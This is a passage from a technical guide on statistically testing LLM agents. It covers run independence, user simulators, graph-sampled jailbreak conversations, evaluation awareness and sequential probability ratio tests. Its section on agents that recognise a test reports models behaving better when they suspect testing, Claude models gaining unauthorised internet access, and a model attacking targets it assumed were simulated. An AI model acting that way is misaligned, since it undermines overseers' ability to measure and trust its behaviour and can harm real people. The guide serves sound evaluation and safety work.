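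The set-up that runs may also differ from the one specified. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Their instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Before sampling, a tester can check each restriction with a script that tries to break it, such as by contacting an outside address or deleting a protected file.

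### Keeping runs independent

The usual statistical tests assume that all runs come from the same population and are independent. Independence means that, once p is known, the result of one run doesn't help predict the result of another.

Test software can easily violate this assumption. If a cache returns a stored reply whenever the same request arrives, ten runs may be ten copies of one. A cache that only saves the model's processing of a shared opening text doesn't cause this problem, because the model still samples each reply afresh. If the agent keeps notes between runs, one early user who says "just handle it" can affect every later run. If the first run deletes the invoices and nobody restores them, the second finds nothing to delete and passes vacuously.

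The tester should therefore switch off any cache of complete replies and restore a saved copy of the files, accounts and notes before each run. An agent that has a memory in real use should also have one in the tests, but as part of the starting state, so the tester draws a set of notes for each run instead of letting them build up from one test to the next. Running the tasks in random order also helps, because a pass rate that drifts from the first runs to the last then suggests that something has carried over.

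Repeated tasks cause dependence even if the software resets everything. If the agent passes nine runs on one request, it will probably pass the tenth, because the request is probably an easy one. Suppose the tester draws k tasks at random and runs each of them m times. Milletarì and Kundu split the variance of the average pass rate into two parts:

Var = τ² / k + E[p(x)(1 − p(x))] / (k·m).

Here τ² is the variance of p(x) between tasks, and E stands for the average over tasks. Repeating each task more often shrinks only the second part. The within-task correlation r is the share of a single run's variance that comes from differences between tasks, so r = τ² / (p(1 − p)). Substituting this gives

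Var = [p(1 − p) / (k·m)] × [1 + (m − 1)·r].

The first factor is the variance that k·m independent runs would have, and the second is how much repeating tasks multiplies that variance. With 10 runs per task and r = 0.3, the second factor is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. A test with 29 tasks and 290 runs then gives about as much information as 290 / 3.7 ≈ 78 independent runs. If the true rate is 95%, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points, compared with 1.3 for 290 independent runs.

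Repeating the same tasks more times adds little information. However often the agent runs them, 29 tasks provide at most as much information as 29 / 0.3 ≈ 97 independent runs, while 290 different tasks run once each provide as much as 290. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each. Treating the 400 results as independent gave a standard error of 0.025, but accounting for which results came from the same task gave 0.073, which is 2.93 times as large.

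These figures apply to a claim about tasks in general. If the requirement covers only the 29 tasks on the list, with equal weights, the differences between tasks add no uncertainty and the τ² term disappears. The 290 runs then give about the same precision as 290 / 0.7 ≈ 414 runs on tasks drawn at random from the list. A tester should decide which claim to make before the first run. For a claim about tasks in general, the simplest design draws a new task for every run, which also suits a test that may stop at any point.

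### An average and a guarantee for each task

Suppose the office agent handles ten types of task equally often. It follows the approval rule in every run on nine of them, but in only half of the runs on the tenth, paying a new supplier. Then

p = (9 × 100% + 50%) / 10 = 95%,

and the agent meets the requirement. A user who mostly pays new suppliers still sees a violation in every second run. The verdict is also fragile, since p falls to 90% if such payments grow from 10% to 20% of the agent's work.

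An average pass rate can hide tasks where a model got worse, as well as tasks it does poorly on. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after extra training on simulated business tasks. Its average pass rate on 104 banking tasks rose from 47.9% to 62.4%, but its observed pass rate fell on 28 of them.

A stricter requirement is that p(x) ≥ 0.95 for every type of task. The tester runs a separate test for each type and passes the agent only if it passes all ten. This doesn't raise the false pass rate β, because an agent that is unacceptable on one type must still pass the test for that type. But it does raise the chance of a false fail. If each test has a false fail rate α of 5%, an agent that is acceptable on all ten types can fail at least one test up to 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40% of the time. Setting α to 0.5% for each type lowers this limit to about 5%, but requires more runs.

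Requiring every task type to pass may be unrealistic when there are hundreds. The tester can instead report the fraction of types that meet the threshold (90% of types in the example) and name the worst ones. Counting the types whose observed pass rates meet the threshold is an unreliable way to estimate this fraction when each type has few runs. With 10 runs per type, only a perfect score is above 95%. A type with a true pass rate of 97% gets a perfect score 74% of the time, and one with a true rate of 80% does so 11% of the time. The tester therefore needs either far more runs per type or an analysis that separates real differences between types from chance.

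A tester who can't run every task should at least cover every group of tasks, such as a subject area or a code repository. Huang replayed finished benchmarks to find what share of the tasks would usually have been enough to reach the same verdict on whether one agent beats another, with each group represented roughly in proportion to its size. The share was 15% for AppWorld, which tests the use of apps, 25% for τ-bench, and 90% for SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair. These shares vary too much to provide a standard fraction for the office agent.

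### The simulated user

The user simulator's version, prompt, goal and settings belong in the specification, because changing them can change p as much as changing the agent does.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how far simulators differ from people. In the study, 451 people played the customer on 165 τ-bench tasks, and 31 simulators then played the customer on the same tasks with the same agent (GPT-5.2). The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable ones. This 14-point gap is far larger than the two-point margin a tester might set around a 95% threshold.

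The transcripts suggest why agents tended to succeed more often with simulated users than with people. People wrote short messages in 29.0% of their turns, compared with 1.0% for GPT-4o, and were polite in 15.3%, compared with 49.0% for GPT-4o. Simulators tended to give names, order numbers and dates at once. When something went wrong, they suggested another approach, whereas people complained. With four models fine-tuned to imitate users, agents succeeded less often than with people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the models' trouble following complex role-play instructions.

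Across the 31 simulators, a model's general ability was a poor guide to its realism, except in the GPT series. A prompt written to correct the known faults made some of the simulators' habits more human, but it lowered the overall realism score from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100 and made agent success rates match those with human users less closely. The human data is also limited, because the participants were mostly English-speaking Americans playing a part, with no trip or refund of their own at stake.

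Zhou and colleagues measured task success, but the same habits could bias results for the approval rule in either direction. A simulator that puts everything into its first message might write "delete the 12 old invoices, you have my permission". An agent that then deletes them without asking violates ¬*irr* W *ask* but satisfies ¬*irr* W *approve*. A simulator that never simulates impatience never writes "stop asking", so the tests miss the runs in which the agent obeys.

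A simulator can match the average behaviour of real users and still misrepresent how behaviour varies between them. Suppose 30% of real users refuse every request and the rest refuse none. A simulator that refuses each request independently with probability 0.3 has the same average refusal rate, but it rarely refuses five times in a row. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compares whole distributions of behaviour for this reason. It also cites earlier findings that tests with simulators estimate agent performance poorly and hide differences between demographic groups.

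Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks, both easy and hard, from every domain. For the office agent, the human sample could concentrate on requests that call for a deletion or a payment, since other requests rarely test the rule. Using several simulators shows whether a result depends on one model or prompt, but the simulators may all share the same faults. No fixed distribution describes a user who is trying to cause a violation, so such users are a separate problem.

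### Conversations drawn from a graph

A tester can also define the user's side of the conversation mathematically. *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) does this with C³LLM, a framework that estimates how often a chatbot gives dangerous information during a conversation. The property is F *harm*, which holds if, at some turn, the reply gives the information that a particular harmful question asks for.

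They start from 68 such questions, 28 on chemical and biological weapons and 40 on cybercrime. For each, language models write milder questions around a related person or book. A question about explosives, for example, might lead to questions about Alfred Nobel. The resulting 100 questions per scenario become the nodes of a graph. An edge joins two questions if they score between 0.4 and 0.8 on a standard measure of similarity in meaning, so neighbours are related without being near-copies.

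A conversation is a random walk of five questions. The process is Markov because its state consists of the current question and the set of questions already used, which also prevents repeats. Only the choice of questions works this way. The chatbot sees the whole conversation, so the method needs no assumption about its internal state. Wang and colleagues define four distributions:

- **Random node:** each question comes from the whole set, regardless of edges. With probability 0.2, the software puts a jailbreak in front of it, a text meant to switch off the chatbot's refusals.
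- **Graph path:** the questions follow the edges. The software picks the last question first and works backwards.
- **Graph path with a harmful end:** the same, but the last question must be close to the harmful one.
- **Adaptive:** if the chatbot answers, the next question is more likely to be closer to the harmful one. If it refuses, the next is more likely to be further away. The favoured neighbours get 2.5 times the weight of the others.

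For each scenario and distribution, they sampled 50 conversations, had GPT-4o judge the replies, and calculated a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion. The table gives the median lower and upper bounds over the cybercrime scenarios for three of the six models, all from 2025.

| Model | Random node with jailbreaks | Graph path | Graph path, harmful end | Adaptive |
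|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.1–93.5% | 47.2–75.3% | 54.3–81.3% | 54.3–81.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8–20.5% | 12.3–37.1% | 19.5–46.7% | 19.5–46.7% |
| Nova Premier | 0.0–7.1% | 0.1–10.6% | 0.1–10.6% | 0.0–7.1% |

The measured risk depends heavily on the choice of distribution. Random questions with jailbreaks were the most dangerous for DeepSeek-R1 and the least dangerous for Claude Sonnet 4, so a report that used only one distribution would misjudge one of the two models. Longer conversations also raised the bounds for several models. Under the adaptive distribution, a chatbot's refusals affect which questions come next, so two models tested with the same selection rule get different mixes of questions.

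Each interval applies to one scenario, so the median of their bounds does not bound the rate for cybercrime as a whole. The intervals are also calculated as if the judge's verdicts were correct. Fifty conversations are too few to verify a strict requirement. Even with no harmful replies, the upper bound is 7.1%, so this design could not show that any model stays below 5%.

The office agent could have a similar graph, with nodes such as "clear out the old invoices", "yes, go ahead", "not those ones" and "just handle it". The tester could take the transition probabilities from real conversations, and another tester could then reproduce the population exactly.

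### Populations written as programs

Defining the C³LLM distributions took several pages, and a small change would mean rewriting some of the definitions. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) offers a programming language for specifying such distributions. A Lumos program holds a graph of scenarios, samples part of it at random, inserts the result into a text template, sends the prompt to the model and checks the response. The programmer gives each option a relative weight, which Lumos converts to a probability. Lumos draws every prompt independently from the same distribution, then calculates a confidence interval from the results. The paper's introductory example is C³LLM's graph path.

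Other programs use the same parts to answer different questions. One certifies that the vision-language model Qwen-VL gives unsafe or incorrect driving advice with at least 90% probability on images of right turns in the rain. Another finds with 95% confidence that Qwen-3 (4B), a small text model, has at least a 24% chance of revealing a private email address under hostile prompts.

A population for the office agent might look like this (in plain pseudocode, not Lumos syntax):

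```
for each run:
    restore the saved files, accounts and notes
    task = draw: remove files (weight 5), pay a bill (3), summarise a report (2)
    user = draw: patient (weight 7), hurried (3)
    run the agent for at most 30 turns
    record whether "not irr W ask" holds
```

Readers can see that half of the tasks involve removing files, and can change that weight to see how p changes. The first line of the loop needs separate work. Lumos treats the system as a black box that turns a prompt into a response, so independent prompts do not guarantee independent runs if the agent's tools make changes that persist between runs. The language also can't be used to check whether three in ten users really are in a hurry.

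### Agents that recognise a test

With enough effort, a tester can copy the population of runs from real use, unless the agent can tell when it is being tested and behaves differently. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise a test, from evaluation invariance, the degree to which behaviour stays the same whether or not the model believes it is being tested.

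Signs that models recognise they are being tested are now common. Anthropic's audits looked for evidence inside the model that it treated the situation as a test and let this shape a choice. cheema reports that 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2 met the threshold for a clear sign, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. The figure does not measure how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction, and cheema criticises Anthropic for not estimating this.

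In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude models a task with an obvious forbidden shortcut. Adding one line to the prompt, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, cut the share of runs in which Fable 5.2 took the shortcut from 34% to 7%. For Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers one artificial task. The design is still a good one for the office agent, whose rates could be compared between runs that start from the same state with and without a sign that this is a test.

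Models that suspect they are being tested do not always behave better. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed AISI's hacking exercise in simulation. The model often reasoned, without good grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model believed nothing was real. Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Newer Claude models did better in the exercise, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree on whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement.

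Sampling more runs doesn't help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the office agent follows the approval rule in 98% of runs in which it suspects a test and 88% of the others. If it suspects a test in 96% of test runs, the rate in testing is

0.96 × 98% + 0.04 × 88% = 97.6%.

If it suspects one in only 10% of real runs, the rate in use is 89%. A larger sample makes the 97.6% estimate more precise but does not reduce the 8.6-point gap. At 50,000 runs, the confidence interval is very narrow and excludes the 89% rate that matters to users.

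If a tester uses only the 4% of test runs in which the agent showed no suspicion, the sample may be unusual in other ways, for example because it contains the simplest tasks. The agent may also have recognised the test in these runs without writing it down.

If the product logs the same events as the tests, the same labelling and monitor can check a random sample of real runs. The difference between the pass rates in testing and in real use then measures the combined effect of everything the test population got wrong, including the simulated user and the mix of tasks. Real logs can also supply starting states and requests for the next round of tests, which makes them harder for the agent to recognise as tests. To limit the damage from violations during the first few weeks of real use, the developer can have the delete tool move files to a recoverable store, without changing how the tool appears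 to the agent.

Large collections of logs also help find rare events. After the four incidents with unintended internet access, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from tests and training. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. An earlier scan of about 141,000 transcripts had missed one of the four because it left out some runs that had internet access, so even a very large search can miss incidents if it excludes relevant runs.

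Runs from real use have drawbacks as evidence. Any violation has already affected someone, the tester can't repeat the run from the same state, and the results describe last month's users and model version. Monitoring may also be getting harder. In pre-deployment tests since May 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that many of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than they had expected (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026).

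## Testing the threshold with a sequential probability ratio test

With the population fixed, the formula ¬*irr* W *ask* either holds or fails on each run of the office agent. The tester still has to decide how many runs are enough to judge the 95% requirement. Any number fixed in advance is more than some agents need. If the agent deletes folders without asking in each of the first five of 291 planned runs, the other 286 are unnecessary.

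The sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), from Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945), updates a sum after every run and stops when the sum reaches one of two limits. Younes and Simmons based their version of statistical model checking on this test.

### Two levels and a running sum

Let p be the true probability that a run of the agent satisfies the formula. The tester chooses an acceptable level p₀ and a lower, unacceptable level p₁, with the indifference region between them. The false fail rate α applies to agents with p ≥ p₀, and the false pass rate β applies to agents with p ≤ p₁.

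Suppose that n runs contain v violations. The probability of getting exactly this sequence of results is p₀ⁿ⁻ᵛ(1 − p₀)ᵛ for an agent at p₀, and the same expression with p₁ for an agent at p₁. The second divided by the first is the likelihood ratio:

R = (p₁/p₀)ⁿ⁻ᵛ · ((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))ᵛ.

If R is 10, the results are ten times as probable for an agent at p₁ as for one at p₀. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum that is easy to update:

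S = (n − v) · ln(p₁/p₀) + v · ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)).

S starts at zero. Each compliant run adds ln(p₁/p₀), which is negative, and each violation adds ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)), which is positive. After every run the tester applies this rule:

- pass the agent if S ≤ ln(β/(1 − α))
- fail the agent if S ≥ ln((1 − β)/α)
- otherwise, do another run.

Software does not always use α and β the same way. *UPPAAL-SMC* (Bulychev, David and colleagues, 2012), which describes a tool for checking timed systems, uses α for the false pass rate and β for the false fail rate. A tester who enters unequal rates should check which rate each symbol stands for.

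### Why the limits work

Let A be the value of R at which the test fails the agent, and consider every possible sequence of results that ends in a fail. When the test stops, R is at least A, so each of these sequences is at least A times as probable for an agent at p₁ as for one at p₀. Adding them all up gives

Pr(fail, if p = p₁) ≥ A · Pr(fail, if p = p₀).

The test eventually stops with probability one, so the left side is 1 minus the false pass rate, and the probability on the right is the false fail rate. If R always ended exactly at A, the two sides would be equal, and 1 − β = A·α gives A = (1 − β)/α. The same argument for sequences that end in a pass, where R is at most some value B, gives β = B(1 − α), so B = β/(1 − α). The limits on S are the logarithms of A and B.

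The last result usually carries R slightly past a limit, which statisticians call overshoot, so the limits are approximate. Fischer and Ramdas (2024), in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*, state that the limits still guarantee an actual false fail rate of at most α/(1 − β) and an actual false pass rate of at most β/(1 − α), with a sum of at most α + β. If both target rates are 5%, either actual rate could therefore be slightly above 5%, but not both.

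A tester who needs a strict guarantee can fail the agent at R ≥ 1/α and pass it at R ≤ β. The reason is a result called Ville's inequality, which applies to any quantity that starts at 1, never goes below zero, and on average stays the same from one step to the next. Such a quantity has a probability of at most α of ever reaching 1/α. For an agent at p₀, the average factor by which one run multiplies R is

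p₀ · (p₁/p₀) + (1 − p₀) · ((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)) = p₁ + (1 − p₁) = 1,

so R meets the conditions. For an agent at p₁, 1/R meets them, which gives the bound on false passes.

### A worked example

Let p₀ = 0.95, p₁ = 0.90 and α = β = 0.05. Then

- a compliant run adds ln(0.90/0.95) = −0.054
- a violation adds ln(0.10/0.05) = ln 2 = 0.693
- the limits are ln(0.05/0.95) = −2.944 and ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.944.

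An agent with no violations passes after 55 runs (2.944 / 0.054, rounded up). Each violation cancels 0.693 / 0.054 ≈ 12.8 compliant runs, so it delays a pass by about 14 runs, including the violation itself. Since the sum depends only on the number of runs and violations, the tester can use a table instead of logarithms.

| Violations so far | Pass at run | Fail if the latest violation came by run |
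|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55 | – |
| 1 | 69 | – |
| 2 | 83 | – |
| 3 | 96 | – |
| 4 | 110 | – |
| 5 | 124 | 14 |
| 6 | 138 | 28 |
| 7 | 152 | 42 |
| 8 | 166 | 56 |

On a graph of violations (v) against runs (n), the two limits are parallel straight lines. The agent fails when v ≥ 0.0724n + 3.94 and passes when v ≤ 0.0724n − 3.94.

The decimals of π can simulate an agent repeatably, with each pair of digits (14, 15, 92, 65 and so on) standing for one run. For an agent with a true rate of 95%, the pairs 00 to 04 count as violations. The only violation before run 80 is 03, at run 43. The sum is −2.929 after run 68 and −2.983 after run 69, so the agent passes at run 69.

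For an agent with a true rate of 90%, the pairs 00 to 09 count as violations, and the test on the same digits is now longer.

| Run | Violations so far | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0 | −1.73 |
| 49 | 5 | 1.09 |
| 79 | 6 | 0.21 |
| 104 | 10 | 1.85 |
| 143 | 11 | 0.49 |
| 156 | 15 | 2.77 |
| 164 | 16 | 3.09 |

The agent fails the test at run 164. Its first 32 runs were all compliant, which on their own would have looked like good evidence that it met the threshold.

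Overshoot matters more at the fail limit than at the pass limit, because a violation can carry the sum up to 0.693 past the fail limit, while a compliant run can carry it at most 0.054 past the pass limit. With these bounds, the argument above puts the actual false pass rate between 4.7% and 5.1% and the actual false fail rate between 2.5% and 5.0%. Using the strict limits of ±2.996 instead of ±2.944 delays a pass without violations by one run and adds about three runs to the average test of an agent that complies in 95% of runs. The increase is small enough that the office agent's tester may as well use the strict limits.

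Fischer and Ramdas also reduce the waste from overshoot by enlarging the steps of R near a limit as much as the error guarantee allows. In simulations with normally distributed data and only a fail limit, this reduced the sample size by 3.4% to 11.8%. The gain was small on yes/no data from a simulated election audit, where each observation moved the ratio only slightly.

### The average number of runs

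Wald's approximation for the length of the test rests on a simple identity: the average final sum equals the average number of runs times the average change per run. For an agent at 0.95, the average change is

0.95 × (−0.0541) + 0.05 × 0.693 = −0.0167.

The sum ends near −2.944 in 95% of tests and near 2.944 in the other 5%, so its average final value is about −2.650. Dividing the size of that value by the average change per run gives 2.650 / 0.0167 ≈ 159 runs. For an agent at 0.90, the average change is 0.0207 and the test takes 128 runs on average.

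At p ≈ 0.928 the sum has no tendency to rise or fall, so the identity becomes zero divided by zero. A version with squares still works. It divides the average squared final sum, about 2.944² = 8.67, by the average squared change, 0.0375, which gives about 231 runs. These figures ignore overshoot, so the true averages are somewhat higher, especially for agents that fail.

A fixed-size test with the same error rates needs about 291 runs by the usual normal approximation. The SPRT therefore needs about 45% fewer runs on average for an agent at 0.95, 56% fewer for one at 0.90 and 21% fewer for one near 0.928. The reduction can be larger for agents far outside the indifference region. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) reports 78% fewer trials in tests of LLM agents.

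The chance of passing at other true rates comes from a related formula. Find the number h, other than zero, for which

p · (p₁/p₀)ʰ + (1 − p) · ((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))ʰ = 1.

The chance of passing is then approximately (Aʰ − 1) / (Aʰ − Bʰ). This formula gives 1 − α at p₀, where h = 1, and β at p₁, where h = −1.

| True rate | Chance of passing | Average number of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 99.9% | 93 |
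| 0.95 | 95% | 159 |
| 0.94 | 82% | 206 |
| 0.928 | 50% | 231 |
| 0.92 | 30% | 211 |
| 0.90 | 5% | 128 |

### How far the optimality result reaches

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* that if another test's false fail rate at p₀ and false pass rate at p₁ are no higher than the SPRT's, it needs at least as many runs on average as the SPRT, both when p = p₀ and when p = p₁. This holds for any stopping rule, including a fixed number of runs.

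The theorem compares tests by the error rates they actually achieve. With Wald's approximate limits, these differ from the α and β the tester asked for, so a test with error rates closer to 5% could need fewer runs. Fischer and Ramdas make this point about the approximate limits, which many software packages use. The theorem is also about the average number of runs, so a particular test can need many more than 159, and no number is certain to be enough.

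The theorem also doesn't cover rates between the two levels. In the example, the SPRT still needs fewer runs on average than the fixed-size test at these rates. But with α = β = 0.001, it averages about 1,273 runs when the rate is near 0.928, compared with 1,025 for a fixed-size test. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test* lists research on tests designed for this middle range, including work by Weiss (1962) on minimising the largest average number of runs.

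No test performs well at every true rate close to the threshold. *On Hypothesis Testing for Statistical Model Checking* (Reijsbergen, de Boer and colleagues, 2014) groups tests by their weakness when the true rate is very near the threshold. Some, including the SPRT, may give the wrong verdict more often than the stated error rate. Others may give no verdict. A few avoid both problems but can take an extremely large number of runs, and Reijsbergen and colleagues knew of no model-checking tool that offered them. The SPRT is a sensible choice for the office agent if the tester doesn't mind which verdict an agent inside the indifference region gets.

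### Choosing the levels

The requirement P≥0.95[¬*irr* W *ask*] does not determine p₀ and p₁. The tester could set the acceptable level p₀ to 0.95, as in the example, and tolerate that agents slightly below it will often pass. If the developer has promised users a minimum of 95%, the unacceptable level p₁ should be 0.95 instead, with p₀ above it. Younes and Simmons put the threshold midway between p₁ and p₀. The next table compares these choices, all with α = β = 0.05, and adds a narrower region.

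| p₀ and p₁ | Runs to pass with no violations | Average at p₀ | Average at p₁ | Average near the hardest rate | Fixed-size test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.90 | 55 | 159 | 128 | 231 | 291 |
| 0.97 and 0.93 | 70 | 172 | 132 | 243 | 307 |
| 0.98 and 0.95 | 95 | 218 | 163 | 304 | 386 |
| 0.96 and 0.94 | 140 | 664 | 584 | 1,016 | 1,271 |

Treating 95% as a strict minimum adds only about 60 runs to the average test of an agent at the acceptable level, provided the developer can build an agent that reaches 98%. An agent at 96% would often fail that test even though it meets the requirement. Narrowing the indifference region around 95% from four percentage points to two has a larger effect: it roughly quadruples the number of runs.

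The levels should reflect the consequences of a verdict, not a guess about the agent. Reijsbergen and colleagues distinguish the indifference level, which sets when the investigator stops caring about a wrong answer, from her expectation of the true probability. For the office agent, p₁ could be the violation rate at which the developer would withdraw the product if it knew the rate. p₀ could be the rate at which holding back a release would do more harm than the remaining violations. If the two are so close that the test would take thousands of runs, the tester should report that the budget is too small to answer the question, rather than widen the region between them and thereby change the question.

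*Hypothesis testing for statistical model checking*, a web page by members of the same group, lets users change the error rates and the indifference level and see how several tests behave.

### Choosing the error rates

Wald (1945), in *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action*, leaves the investigator to decide which risks are affordable. Doing so requires a cost for each kind of error. Suppose, with invented numbers, that releasing an unacceptable office agent costs $50,000 in lost files, that blocking an acceptable one costs $5,000 in delay, and that each run costs $2. From experience, one candidate version in five is unacceptable. If every candidate is at exactly p₀ or p₁, the expected cost of a test is

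0.8 × (α · 5,000 + 2 · N₀) + 0.2 × (β · 50,000 + 2 · N₁),

where N₀ and N₁ are the average numbers of runs at the two levels. With p₀ = 0.95, p₁ = 0.90 and α kept at 5%, three values of β compare as follows.

| False pass rate β | N₀ | N₁ | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 159 | 128 | $1,005 |
| 1% | 250 | 141 | $756 |
| 0.1% | 381 | 145 | $877 |

Of the three, a false pass rate of 1% requires the fewest runs. Reducing β mainly lengthens the tests of good agents, because it moves the pass limit further away and leaves the fail limit almost where it was. Tests of bad agents are the ones that mainly lengthen when α is reduced. Lowering the error rates also adds fewer runs than narrowing the indifference region. Cutting both α and β from 5% to 1%, a fivefold reduction, raises the average at 0.95 by 70%, from 159 to 270 runs.

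Researchers have proposed tests that take costs directly as input. Reijsbergen and colleagues describe one that takes the cost of a run relative to the cost of accepting a false hypothesis, and sets the limits to minimise the expected total cost. It also needs a prior distribution for p, like the "one in five" above, and its result depends on that prior.

### Capping the number of runs

Budgets are finite, so the tester needs a rule for a test that reaches neither limit. A sound rule is to fix a cap on the number of runs before the first run and report "inconclusive" if the test reaches it. Reijsbergen and colleagues treat a time-out this way. Stopping early cannot raise the chance of crossing a limit by mistake, so the guarantees of the strict limits still hold. Treating the sum as a continuous random walk suggests that, for an agent near 0.928, a quarter to a third of tests remain undecided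 after 300 runs and about one in ten after 500.

Passing every agent that has not failed by the cap changes the test. With a cap of 50 runs, for example, no agent could reach the pass limit, and all but the worst would pass by default. A tester who must give a verdict at the cap can write down the rule in advance (such as passing the agent if the sum is negative) and recompute both error rates for the whole procedure. The calculation is exact and quick because the state of the test is just the number of runs and the number of violations. Starting from zero runs, a program can compute the probability of each state one run at a time, removing the states that reach a limit.

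Another design, described by Reijsbergen and colleagues, can return "inconclusive" for agents near the threshold. It applies two SPRTs to the same runs, one comparing the threshold with a higher level and the other comparing it with a lower one. For the office agent, these could be 0.98 against 0.95 and 0.95 against 0.90. The agent passes if both tests favour their higher level and fails if both favour their lower level. If the tests disagree, the result is inconclusive, and the agent's rate is probably close to 95%. A pass in this design is evidence against a rate of 95% or less, whereas a pass in the single test of 0.95 against 0.90 is not.

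Setting β to zero removes the pass limit. The test can then only fail the agent, and the chance that it ever fails an agent at p₀ is at most α. This suits a developer who wants an alarm after release. But the sum keeps falling while the agent behaves well, which delays the alarm if the agent later gets worse. After 1,000 runs at 95%, the sum is about −16.7. If an update then lowers the rate to 90%, the alarm takes about 950 more runs on average.

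### Testing a conditional property

An agent that never asks can pass the test above if few runs involve an irreversible action. The tester may therefore prefer to test the conditional rate, which is how often the agent asks first among runs in which the user's request calls for a deletion or a payment.

The only change to the SPRT is that a run in which the condition does not arise adds zero to the sum. Suppose the condition arises with probability r, regardless of the agent's conditional rate. A run without it has probability 1 − r at both levels, so it multiplies the likelihood ratio by (1 − r)/(1 − r) = 1. A compliant run with the condition multiplies the ratio by r·p₁ / (r·p₀) = p₁/p₀, as before. The tester doesn't need to know r, and the limits stay the same.

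The argument fails if the agent can affect which runs count, as it can when the tester counts only runs that contain an irreversible action. The tester should therefore use the request to decide whether a run counts, before looking at the verdict.

Only the counted runs provide evidence. With the levels of the worked example, the test needs about 159 counted runs on average for an agent at 0.95. If one request in ten calls for a deletion or a payment, that takes about 1,590 runs in total. Drawing only requests that meet the condition, in the same proportions as in real use, requires fewer runs. If deletions and payments must each meet the requirement, each needs its own sum and verdict.

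### Common errors

Setting the levels after seeing the results invalidates the test. In the simulation above, the agent at 90% complied in its first 32 runs but had not yet passed with p₁ = 0.90. A tester who then decided that only agents below 85% are unacceptable could pass it at once, because with p₁ = 0.85 a pass takes only 27 runs without a violation. Repeating the test until it gives the desired result has a similar effect. An agent at 90% passes one test with probability 5%, but at least one of ten with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%. The levels, error rates, cap and number of attempts belong in a dated plan, and the report should include every test that was started.

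A pass is evidence against p₁, but it does not mean that p is above p₀. In the worked example, an agent at 94% misses the 95% requirement but passes 82% of the time, and one at 92% passes 30% of the time. The share of passing agents that are unacceptable can also differ from the false pass rate, because it depends on the mix of candidates. If 900 of 1,000 candidates are at 90% and the other 100 are at 95%, then 45 unacceptable agents and 95 acceptable ones pass, so about a third of the passes are wrong.

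Running tests in parallel can change the verdict even when every run is sound. Suppose the tester starts 200 runs at once on an agent that complies in 95% of runs, so about ten will be violations. Runs in which the agent deletes without asking tend to be shorter because the agent doesn't wait for an answer. If every violation finishes before any compliant run, and the software adds results as they arrive, the test fails the agent at the fifth violation, before counting any compliant runs. The probability that the batch contains at least five violations is about 97%.

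Bulychev and colleagues demonstrated the effect on a small model that succeeds with probability 0.58. A successful run takes 100 time units and a failed run takes one. They tested whether the probability of success was at least 0.5. As the number of processor cores rose from 1 to 20, the chance of getting the correct answer, "yes", fell towards zero.

The solution is to fix the order of the runs before they start. *Distributed Parametric and Statistical Model Checking* (Bulychev, David and colleagues, 2011) builds on a method by Younes that counts results in rounds, with the same number from each computer. If a result is late, the software can calculate the sum twice, counting that run first as a success and then as a failure, and stop early only if the verdict is the same. Bulychev and colleagues collect results in batches and keep early arrivals in a buffer, so fast computers don't have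 to wait for slow ones after every run. For the office agent, it is enough to number the runs and add their results in numerical order. Runs that hang need their own scoring rule, because dropping them also favors runs that finish first.

Labelling errors shift the observed rate. With the LLM judge from the earlier example, which flags 95% of violations and 3% of clean runs, an agent with a true rate of 95% appears to be at 92.4% and passes the test only about 40% of the time. If the judge's error rates are well known, the tester can convert both levels in the same way, from 0.95 to 0.924 and from 0.90 to 0.878, and run the SPRT with the converted levels.

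Correlated runs make the sum move too quickly. The agent fails if there are five violations in the first 14 runs, and ten repeats of one difficult request could produce all five. Drawing a new task for each run avoids this.

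## Estimating the probability, rare violations and long conversations

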